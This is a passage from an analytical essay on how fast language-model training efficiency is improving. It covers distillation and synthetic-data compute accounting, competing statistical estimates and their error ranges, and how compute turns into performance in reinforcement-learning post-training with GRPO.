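The commenter who had put the number of innovations in the field at more than 40 raised a third objection. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to reach the same HellaSwag score. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at benchmarks, so the commenter took this as evidence of large gains from other sources. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison can't separate the effect of better data from that of DeepMind's unpublished methods. It also isn't evidence of progress over time, since Gopher is the older model.

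### Compute that distillation leaves out

Distillation can produce very large apparent savings because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, or student. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30 times.

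Suppose BERT took 100 units of compute to train and DistilBERT took 3. Producing the student from scratch required 103 units, so the first student saved no training compute. If the teacher's compute were divided among ten students, each would account for 13 units, a gain of nearly 8 times. A developer who already has access to the teacher needs only 3 units, which is why distillation matters so much for catch-up progress. But a developer with 100 units and no better teacher than BERT cannot use distillation to build a stronger model.

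Synthetic data creates the same accounting problem. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) studies how to train longer on a limited supply of text, either by repeating it or by having a model paraphrase it. Its figures for training compute exclude the compute used to generate the paraphrases, on the grounds that this happens outside the training run. The excluded compute can be substantial. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model, while training on it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter of the model being trained. If the generating model has three times as many parameters, generating the text takes about as much compute as training on it once.

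Prices can mislead in the same way. Researchers at Berkeley trained the reasoning model Sky-T1 for less than $450, and Quanta Magazine reports that it performed similarly to a much larger model. The $450 excludes the cost of developing the teacher model and the existing model that the team started from.

For newer models, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the compute saving depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. To reach a given score, these distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude less on MATH. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%.

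Ho, who wrote the article, guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold when the student has to keep a broad range of abilities. That could explain a good part of one year's gain, but it is less clear that distillation can do so every year. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that distillation gives a single large improvement, after which small models improve only as fast as the large ones they copy. Byrnes replied that better teachers keep making better students of the same size, so the compute needed to reach a fixed score continues to fall. They can both be right, but the continuing gain then depends on someone training better teachers, and the student's compute budget also leaves out the compute used for that training.

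Data from people may have a similar limit. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought considers it plausible that data quality accounts for a large fraction of measured efficiency gains. So far, filtering and expert demonstrations have brought training data closer to the best human work. To go further, AI systems would have to create better examples than any they could copy, which should be harder. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data better than human work. It also notes that data in many areas has been approaching the human level, so the effect may be small if progress in those areas has not slowed.

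### A newer model with GPT-3's compute

Epoch AI compared gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 on MMLU and found a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. This comparison avoids some of these problems because the two models used about the same training compute. The models were released a little over five years apart, so the total gain is roughly 40- to 4,000-fold.

The architecture did change. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes a mixture-of-experts transformer based on the designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It has 20.9 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion for each token, about a fiftieth of GPT-3's 175 billion. By the 6ND rule, the same compute could therefore train it on about 50 times as many tokens. Some of the gain must come from this different balance of model size and data, which changes the method as well as the amount of text.

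Longer reasoning explains little of the result. The web page *gpt-oss-20b*, which collects OpenAI's published scores, lists the model's MMLU score as 80.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.3% at its highest.

Training data aimed at the test could explain much more of the gain. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and Millidge says developers now produce this kind of material in bulk. gpt-oss-20b may also have been trained on a stronger model's outputs, as a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggested. OpenAI's older models, which provide the baseline, had far less data of either kind.

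Nobody has measured the share due to data, but Patel and Han's result allows a rough guess. If better web text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 here too, it would account for 30% to 70% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, before counting synthetic questions or distillation. This assumes that a result from tiny models holds at a scale tens of thousands of times larger. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the comparison as evidence that algorithms alone improve by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

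### Fast progress without known distillation

Distillation cannot explain all the high estimates, because the main Rosetta Stone calculation leaves out models known to be distilled and still gives about 6 times a year. The remaining models still benefit from filtered data and expert-written answers. But the gains researchers have measured directly are much smaller. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57 times a year, which includes data and recipes, would leave a factor of almost 4 a year to explain. Post-training, larger runs and data aimed at particular benchmarks could all contribute to this gap, but no study has measured them together.

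The data explanation also fits the threefold estimate less well than the higher estimates. The threefold estimate comes from perplexity on fixed collections of text, and better training data probably improves perplexity less than it improves benchmark scores. In the original fit, most of the gain came from data efficiency, but Ho considers this weak support for the data view. Either better algorithms or better text can raise data efficiency.

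Models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Ho still thinks data explains this better than scale does. He is not convinced, however, that data and scale together account for the full million-fold gain.

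## Why the error ranges are so wide

Existing data show that training efficiency is improving, but they do not establish how fast. Central estimates for language models run from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year, and some of their error ranges reach into the hundreds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives one of the figures in the table from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete.

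| Estimate | Period | Training stage | Method | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Pre-training | Retraining old and new recipes on old and new data | 1.57× | – |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.23× (first version), 2.1× (latest revision) | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Formula fitted to perplexity | 3× | 1.5–64× (90% interval) |
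| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Formula fitted to task length | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95% interval) |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2020–2025 | Not separated | Comparison of two models | – | 2–5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | To 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Formula fitted to capability scores | 6× | 1–50× (95% intervals for three model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct check | To 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Lines through models of similar capability | 10× | 2–400× (lowest and highest line) |
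| Lifland | To 2025 | Not separated | Judgment based on model comparisons | 6.3× | – |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Lines through models with the same score, plus judgment | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) |
| Anson Ho's own guess, 2026 | Recent years | All training | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

These ranges measure different things. The 64 is the upper end of a statistical interval, the 400 comes from the steepest of ten lines, and Scher's 200 is one person's judgment. A statistical interval mainly shows how much the answer changes when researchers resample their data. If the formula is wrong, every resample is wrong in the same way, so the interval does not include that error.

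Epoch AI's 2026 summary also gives some figures that differ from those in the papers. It labels the range of 1.5 to 64 as a 95% interval, but the paper's abstract gives it as 90%. It also rounds Whitfill and colleagues' result to 3, with a range of 2 to 40. The largest discrepancy is in a check from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that estimates the benefit of compute from all models at once. The summary lists the check's result as 20 times a year, while the paper's appendix gives 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models count as leading.

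### How one estimate's range grew

In March 2024, the abstract of Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The conference version later that year gave the same halving time but a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year, even though the confidence level was only 90%.

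Ho's 2026 article attributes the wider range to updated data. The team did recheck its dataset and correct some errors, but the appendix of the conference version gives another reason. The team also changed how it combined results from different formulas. It first pooled the ten best combinations of a formula and a regularization strength (a setting that discourages extreme values), so one formula could appear several times. Later it used each formula once, with its best regularization strength, so the pool covered more ways of describing progress.

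The abstract also switched from one kind of range to another. The 5 to 14 months came from the preferred formula alone, and the 2 to 22 months came from the whole pool. The 95% intervals for both kinds show how much this matters:

| Version | Formulas included | 95% interval for the halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred | 4.5–14.3 months | 1.8–6.3× |
| March 2024 | Ten best combinations | 1.5–17.6 months | 1.6–256× |
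| NeurIPS 2024 | Preferred | 2.4–14.8 months | 1.8–32× |
| NeurIPS 2024 | One version of each formula | 0.9–24.6 months | 1.4–10,000× |

The first version of the paper therefore already contained a range that reached 256 times a year, though not in its abstract. Much of the apparent loss of precision comes from reporting the uncertainty that was there from the start.

The upper ends look absurd partly because converting halving times in months to yearly factors magnifies small differences. A halving time of two months means a factor of 64 a year, and a halving time of one month means 4,096. The unrounded lower end of the 90% interval is 1.7 months, which gives a factor of 133 a year, while rounding it to two months gives 64. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be skeptical of such fast rates and that they include them for transparency.

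The result also depends on how training text is counted. The main analysis uses the size of each dataset and ignores repeated passes through it. When the team counted every token a model processed, including repeats, the median halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, which raises the yearly factor from 3.9 to 16. When they also assumed a single pass for every model with an unknown number of passes, they could no longer detect a statistically significant gain. They distrust both variants because repeated text is less valuable for training, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. Two versions that account for this gave halving times of 3.4 and 5.8 months.

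### Two rates that fit the same data

Leading developers have used better methods and more compute at the same time. A statistical fit therefore has trouble telling which of the two raised performance. An invented example with four models shows the problem. Each year, training compute rises tenfold and the best score rises by 10 points. Two explanations reproduce every score exactly:

| Year | Training compute | Score | Slow progress in methods | Fast progress in methods |
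|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10^22 FLOP | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2023 | 10^23 FLOP | 30 | 20 + 8 from compute + 2 from methods | 20 + 4 from compute + 6 from methods |
| 2024 | 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 20 + 16 + 4 | 20 + 8 + 12 |
| 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 50 | 20 + 24 + 6 | 20 + 12 + 18 |

In the slow explanation, ten times more compute is worth 8 points and a year of better methods is worth 2. The yearly efficiency gain is then 10^(2/8), or 1.8 times. In the fast explanation, compute is worth 4 points and methods 6, which gives 10^(6/4), or 32 times. More models from the same trend would not narrow this range, because both explanations would fit them equally well.

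A model that departs from the trend would help distinguish the slow explanation from the fast one. For example, a model trained in 2025 with only 10^22 FLOP would score 26 under the slow explanation and 38 under the fast one. Real datasets contain such models, so researchers can get an answer, but it depends heavily on these unusual models.

The Rosetta Stone calculation deals with this problem by estimating the benefit of compute within model families that share a training recipe. A check that uses all models at once counts some of the improvement from better methods as a benefit of compute, so the estimated benefit of extra compute, k, rises from 0.168 to 0.22. This lowers the estimated yearly gain for the most capable models from 6 times to 2.7 times. Ho and colleagues recognize this bias but include the check because it draws on many more models than the three families in the main analysis.

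### Differences between laboratories

The formula in the 2024 paper also assumes that all organizations have equally good methods at any given date, but models that depart from the trend often come from different organizations. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, matched two newer model families with about a tenth of the compute. If efficiency triples each year, that difference equals about two years of progress.

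Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that such differences are probably related to how much compute or data each developer used, because developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If the differences were unrelated to compute and data, they would only add noise.

The bias could make the estimate of progress too low or too high. If the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the fit would attribute some of the benefit of their methods to the amount of data and underestimate progress. But better methods might also let a company release a leading model without using much data. The fit would then make additional data look less useful than it is and overestimate progress.

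Whitfill simplifies the problem by considering only data. If β measures how quickly the loss falls with more data and β_year measures how quickly it falls with the date, the rate of progress is β_year/β, so an estimate of β that is too low makes the rate too high. Experiments that held the methods fixed found a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the fit may overstate progress about ninefold.

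This factor applies to the growth rate, so the halving time would be nine times longer, increasing from eight months to six years. A threefold yearly gain would fall to about 1.13 times. Anson Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating.

However, Whitfill acknowledges that the two values of β may differ for other reasons. The 0.37 describes only the part of the loss that scaling can remove, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no separate term for the remaining loss. A curve that must fall toward zero will usually be shallower than one that levels off above zero. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because their exponents hardly changed when they added the missing term. They suggest that the small scale of their models is responsible.

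Experiments also suggest that a low exponent can occur without selection bias. In Ho and colleagues' fit, loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling experiments found 0.048, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 experiments imply about 0.3. Experimental estimates can therefore differ by about as much as the two figures Whitfill compares.

Whitfill's simulations also produced smaller biases. They used the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' paper and assumed a true gain in data efficiency of 1.57 times a year. The estimated gain fell to 1.18 times when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and rose to 2.5 times, about double the true growth rate on a log scale, when the correlation was −0.5. These results depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had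 to guess. The ninefold figure is best treated as an extreme possibility, but the simulations show that even moderate selection can change the estimate substantially.

### An estimate from task length

Three months later, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published an estimate that avoids part of this problem. They used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To find the benefit of extra compute, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Differences between companies cannot bias that comparison. They then calculated

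growth in efficiency = (growth in task length / slope) − growth in training compute

All three growth rates are logarithmic, and the slope is the percentage increase in task length from a 1% increase in compute. A modest error in the slope has a large effect on the estimated efficiency gain because the formula subtracts one large number from another. If task length doubles every seven months and compute grows fivefold a year, their slope of about 0.45 gives an efficiency gain of roughly 2.7 times a year. A slope of 0.35 would give 6 times, and a slope of 0.55 would give 1.7 times.

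The calculation uses the non-Chinese models in METR's data whose training compute is known, and gives an efficiency gain of 3.5 times a year. The 95% interval of 1.9 to 37 comes from resampling those models 10,000 times while varying the slope.

Whitfill and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure includes some of the benefit of post-training and is closer to economically useful work. But they estimated the slope from only two model families, Qwen and Llama. They inferred the Qwen models' task lengths from benchmark scores and tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally does. The largest models also gained somewhat less from extra compute than a straight line predicts. The team thinks this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters changed with model size. Adjusting for this improved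 the fit but did not remove the curve entirely.

The result is some, though not strong, evidence against the ninefold correction. The estimate is still near threefold when the benefit of compute is taken from models with nearly the same methods, but its interval extends to 37 and includes almost every other estimate in the table.

### Missing compute figures and short comparisons

For each model, researchers need a release date, a measure of ability and an estimate of training compute. Companies often do not disclose training compute, and public figures for post-training compute are especially scarce. Ho says this scarcity prevents a reliable estimate of how quickly post-training is becoming more efficient.

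Missing models can change a result as much as inaccurate figures can. Scher's data include Grok 3 as the first model to reach a certain score because there was no good compute estimate for OpenAI's earlier o1. If o1 reached that score with less compute than Grok 3, later models saved less compute than they appear to, and the line should be less steep.

Researchers who look for comparisons may find very few. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* describes a search for newer models that matched Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, with less compute. Only one combination of model and benchmark was usable. Alibaba's Qwen-14B scored 66.3% on MMLU with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 67.6% for Chinchilla with 5.76 × 10^23. The models are 18 months apart, so the efficiency gain is about 1.7 times a year, but one pair is not enough to establish a trend.

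Short gaps between releases greatly magnify errors in the yearly gain. If an estimate of one model's compute is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly gain is wrong by a factor of 1.26 when the comparison covers three years, and by a factor of 16 when it covers three months. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times a year. The 30,000-fold yearly rate at one level of Scher's index is a less extreme example.

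The direct check in the Rosetta Stone paper shows how unstable these lines can be. Ho and colleagues grouped models whose capability scores fell within a band 0.3 units wide. For scores from 1.3 to 1.6, the compute needed fell 300-fold a year. Moving the band up by 0.1, which left two-thirds of it unchanged, reduced the rate to 10-fold. They also held compute roughly constant and found that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. Using their average value for the benefit of compute, they converted that median to about 11 times a year, close to the median of 10 from the other check.

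These methods also have an upward bias. They keep a later model only if it used less compute than every earlier match, so the estimates can never show efficiency getting worse. A model whose compute was underestimated is likely to stay in the analysis, whereas one whose compute was overestimated drops out. Taking the median of many lines reduces the influence of the most extreme results but does not remove this bias.

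### Tests that stop working or change meaning

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, so researchers studying a longer period must link several together, and few models have been tested on both the old and the new ones. Training aimed at popular benchmarks also makes newer models look more efficient than they would on unfamiliar tasks.

Perplexity avoids some of these problems, but a large drop in it doesn't necessarily mean a model has improved as much at other things. An average year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which splitting text into parts of words, instead of whole words, lowered it by 30%. In another, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a model's training text lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59, as much as nearly four years of average progress.

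The team expects most such differences to add noise or produce a one-time jump. They also repeated the analysis using only the models trained on the test's own training text; these models made up about 85% of the dataset. The halving time was 5.7 months, close to the main result of 6.1, but the 90% interval still ran from 1.7 to 12.6 months.

### Whether methods a decade apart can be compared

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training online, doubts that a single rate over many years means anything. He argues that many improvements help only with the models and tests of their time. Filtering text, for example, may help a small model but matter less for a larger one that needs more data. Multiplying such gains together, he argues, exaggerates the total. If a farm grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after, it has not increased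 its fruit harvest a thousandfold. Nobody could use the methods of 2014 and the compute of 2025 to train anything comparable to a modern model.

Nesov prefers direct comparisons on the same data. He cites a paper on the Mamba architecture, in which a modernized transformer was about five times as efficient as the original. Over six years, that is only 1.3 times a year, though it leaves out mixture of experts and better data. Nesov also warns that a careless comparison can show a false gain. In one experiment with the open model OLMo 2, an apparent twofold gain disappeared once the developers finished training properly by gradually reducing the size of the updates.

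A reply to Nesov accepted the principle but questioned how much it matters, because most major improvements have kept helping at larger scales. For example, transformers still beat LSTMs, and the Chinchilla balance between model size and data is still better than the one it replaced. The reply also cited models in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper, where the compute needed to match older models kept falling for as long as three years, in some cases about fourfold a year.

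That evidence supports the claim that gains can accumulate, but it is weaker evidence of how fast. The conference version of the paper replaced those examples with two comparisons whose halving times were 11.7 and 16.6 months, or efficiency gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is better evidence that gains accumulate because it covers five years on one test, although developers may have trained the newer model for that kind of test. Nesov's objection therefore applies most to totals such as 22,000-fold, which link methods that nobody has compared directly at modern scale, and less to comparisons over one or two years, where the models and their uses are similar.

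### What would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that researchers have already learned much of what they can from existing data. Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress includes no new estimate of the yearly rate published between February and September 2026.

The most useful experiment would be to train models with old and new recipes at several compute budgets and give them all the same tests. Several budgets are necessary because a single one cannot show whether the gain grows with scale. Using the same team and hardware for every run would also remove the differences between laboratories. In the invented example, training a model with the 2022 recipe and 10^25 FLOP would settle the question, because it would score 44 under the slow explanation and 32 under the fast one.

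Patel and Han's experiment has much of this design, but it stops at 10^19 FLOP. Repeating it at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 would show whether the gain stays constant, grows or disappears, and would make any extrapolation to the largest models much shorter. Testing the old and new data separately would also help, as would including post-training, where existing experiments provide the least evidence. Ho and Whitfill caution that confirming a result at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

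Those organizations could narrow the range without running new experiments. Companies routinely train small versions of their models before the large one, so they should already have performance curves for many of their past recipes. A few published curves would replace the 12 Llama models on which the main Rosetta Stone estimate depends. Even without the recipes, it would help if companies disclosed whether they distilled the model from a stronger one and how much compute they used for pre-training, for post-training and for generating synthetic data. Researchers trying to measure savings in compute currently have to guess how much was used.

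## How compute turns into performance in reinforcement learning

Companies disclose least about their post-training compute, which also affects performance differently from pre-training compute. In pre-training, loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and a better method usually reaches the same loss with less compute. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates its own training material by attempting problems, and its success rate levels off at a ceiling that depends on the method. A single efficiency factor therefore can't fully describe how two methods compare, because one may improve more slowly at first but eventually reach a higher success rate.

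### Where the compute goes

In each training step, the model generates rollouts, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful rollouts more likely. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for generating a token to the 6 for training on it. For a model with N parameters, each rollout token therefore takes 8N FLOP, only a third more than a token of pre-training text.

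Checking mathematics answers automatically takes almost no compute, but checking takes a lot when another model has to judge the answers. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counts generation, updates and checking separately, and suggests that researchers report how they divided their compute. A larger model uses more FLOP per token, so the same compute budget allows fewer attempts.

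By the 8N rule, updates account for three-quarters of the FLOP. But generation takes most of the time, because a model has to write tokens one after another, while it can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Rollouts for the reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the updates, and the chips running the updates were idle about 75% of the time.

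Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. A reinforcement learning run would therefore usually take more GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) than a pre-training run with the same FLOP. Software that keeps idle chips busy saves GPU-hours but no FLOP, so it counts as an efficiency gain only when compute is measured in GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study, uses GPU-hours, so its efficiency gains include these savings.

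### One step of GRPO

Many current methods are variants of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem.

The model first makes a group of attempts, say 16. The checker gives each one a reward r, for example +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The software then converts each reward into an "advantage":

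advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 attempts were correct instead, the advantages would be 0.58 and −1.73, so a correct attempt changes the model more when correct attempts are rare.

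Next, the software makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other attempts less likely. For each token it calculates ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It then tries to maximize the average, across tokens and attempts, of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × advantage)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c at 0.2, a common setting, raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt by more than 20% in one round of updates brings no further benefit. This prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

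Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO saves the compute this takes by using the group's average reward instead. But it assigns credit crudely, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a solution contains a mistake but ends with the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake too.

When all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem even though the attempts used as much compute as any others. In the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, each update uses 48 problems with 16 attempts of up to about 14,000 tokens. If every attempt reached that length, one update of their 8-billion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10^17 FLOP by the 8N rule and would produce 768 right-or-wrong results, including some from problems that teach the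 model nothing.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute. Most of their experiments trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 updates they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The pass rate is the share of correct attempts. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

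R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 1.7, the model has made 76% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

The team's longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the part between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half of the run closely followed the prediction. Fitting the whole run raised the ceiling only to 65.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, did much worse. When fitted to the same range of 1,500 to 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when they left out the data before 5,000 hours.

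They also tested a much larger model, Meta's mixture-of-experts Llama 4 Scout. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted performance up to 45,000. Scout's ceiling was 71%, and it overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

These predictions are good, but they extend only two or three times beyond the data, whereas forecasts from pre-training scaling laws often cover several orders of magnitude. The held-back problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, although scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose similarly.

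*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives two possible curves from a simplified model of how reinforcement learning changes a language model's choice of strategy. One is S-shaped, and the other is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both are approximations that hold over part of a run. How reliably such curves predicted later training varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

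### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues looked for methods that raise the ceiling and methods that only help the model approach it faster. Several changes had large effects on the ceiling:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
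| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 512 | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 71% |

The arithmetic matters because one program generates the rollouts and another updates the model. Small rounding differences give the same token a different probability in each, which distorts ρ. The team also raised the ceiling by replacing the clipped formula with one that limits each token's weight differently.

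Other choices, such as how to average results across tokens, how to scale the advantages and whether to penalize long attempts, mostly affected speed. PipelineRL reached a similar ceiling much sooner, partly because it reduces idle time. It sends each update to the generating chips immediately instead of alternating between generation and training.

However, the distinction between choices that raise the performance ceiling and choices that affect efficiency is not always clear. In separate tests, the team raised the ceiling by ignoring problems on which every attempt got the same result and by dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Yet the paper's abstract lists the choice and ordering of problems among the details that mainly affect efficiency.

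The team then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per test. Nearly all these versions had ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other, the margin the team estimated from three repeated runs. More precise arithmetic had added 9 points to an earlier recipe but made little difference to this one. As in the pre-training experiments with older transformer components, the value of an improvement depended on what else was in the recipe.

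Some recipes never get near their theoretical ceiling because training breaks down. The team's version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more attempts were cut off for length before reaching an answer. With a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of attempts were cut off.

### Why one efficiency factor is not enough

Rearranging the S-shaped formula gives the compute needed for a chosen pass rate:

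C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

As R approaches the ceiling A, the denominator approaches zero and the compute needed grows without limit. Two recipes with different ceilings therefore have no constant ratio between their costs. The fitted curves for batch sizes of 512 and 2,048 make a good example. Suppose that both runs start at a pass rate of 30%:

| Target pass rate | GPU-hours, batch size 512 | GPU-hours, batch size 2,048 | Efficiency gain from the larger batch |
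|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2,800 | 9,300 | 0.3× |
| 55% | 6,600 | 19,300 | 0.3× |
| 60% | 28,500 | 33,300 | 0.9× |
| 60.4% | 71,000 | 35,400 | 2× |
| 62% | Unreachable | 48,900 | No finite value |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the larger batch would look about three times less efficient than the smaller one, but at 50,000 it would reach scores the smaller batch never could. The point where the two curves cross is uncertain, because an error of 2 points in either ceiling would move it a long way, but the result of the comparison would still depend on the compute budget.

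Pre-training has a milder version of this problem. The gain from some methods varies with compute, but an older method can still, in principle, match a newer one if given more compute. In reinforcement learning, a yearly efficiency factor is meaningful only at a pass rate that both the old and new recipes can reach, so changes in the ceiling must be measured separately.

The ceiling also depends on how many attempts the test allows. Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training made the models better at solving problems on a single attempt, but with 1,024 attempts per problem, they often solved fewer than the original models.

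One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model use strategies that already work more often. Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies in Qwen's attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, the trained Qwen did better than the original with a single attempt (9.9% against 3.8%) and with 1,024 attempts (51% against 34%). Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy was new to the model, and a rare strategy that becomes common can improve both BoxNet scores.

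### How much a right-or-wrong result can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a general reason to expect reinforcement learning to use compute inefficiently. His argument concerns how much information is available for learning. In pre-training, the model can learn from every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training.

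A right-or-wrong result provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields no more than 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For a long software task that takes a million tokens, the yield per token is about 3 million times less than in pre-training. Ord summarizes the reduction as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

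The maximum of one bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time. If its chance of success is p, the expected information is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 0.47 bits when p is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%. That is one reason developers look for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model.

Ord acknowledges that the calculation gives an upper limit on information, and a model may learn much less than this in pre-training. Partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Knowing whether a proof attempt succeeded is also more useful for mathematics than knowing the exact words of a hasty online comment. The factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is therefore not an estimate of how much less efficient reinforcement learning is at improving mathematics scores.

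Ord guesses that the main drawback will be a loss of breadth, with models improving greatly at the tasks they practice but picking up fewer unexpected abilities. Cheng and colleagues' results offer some support. After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen and Gemma changed in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks.

Training on the longest tasks may also be less necessary than Ord assumes. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. If that continues, developers can train on shorter attempts, which provide more information per token, and still get models that handle longer tasks.

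### Why the early growth was cheap

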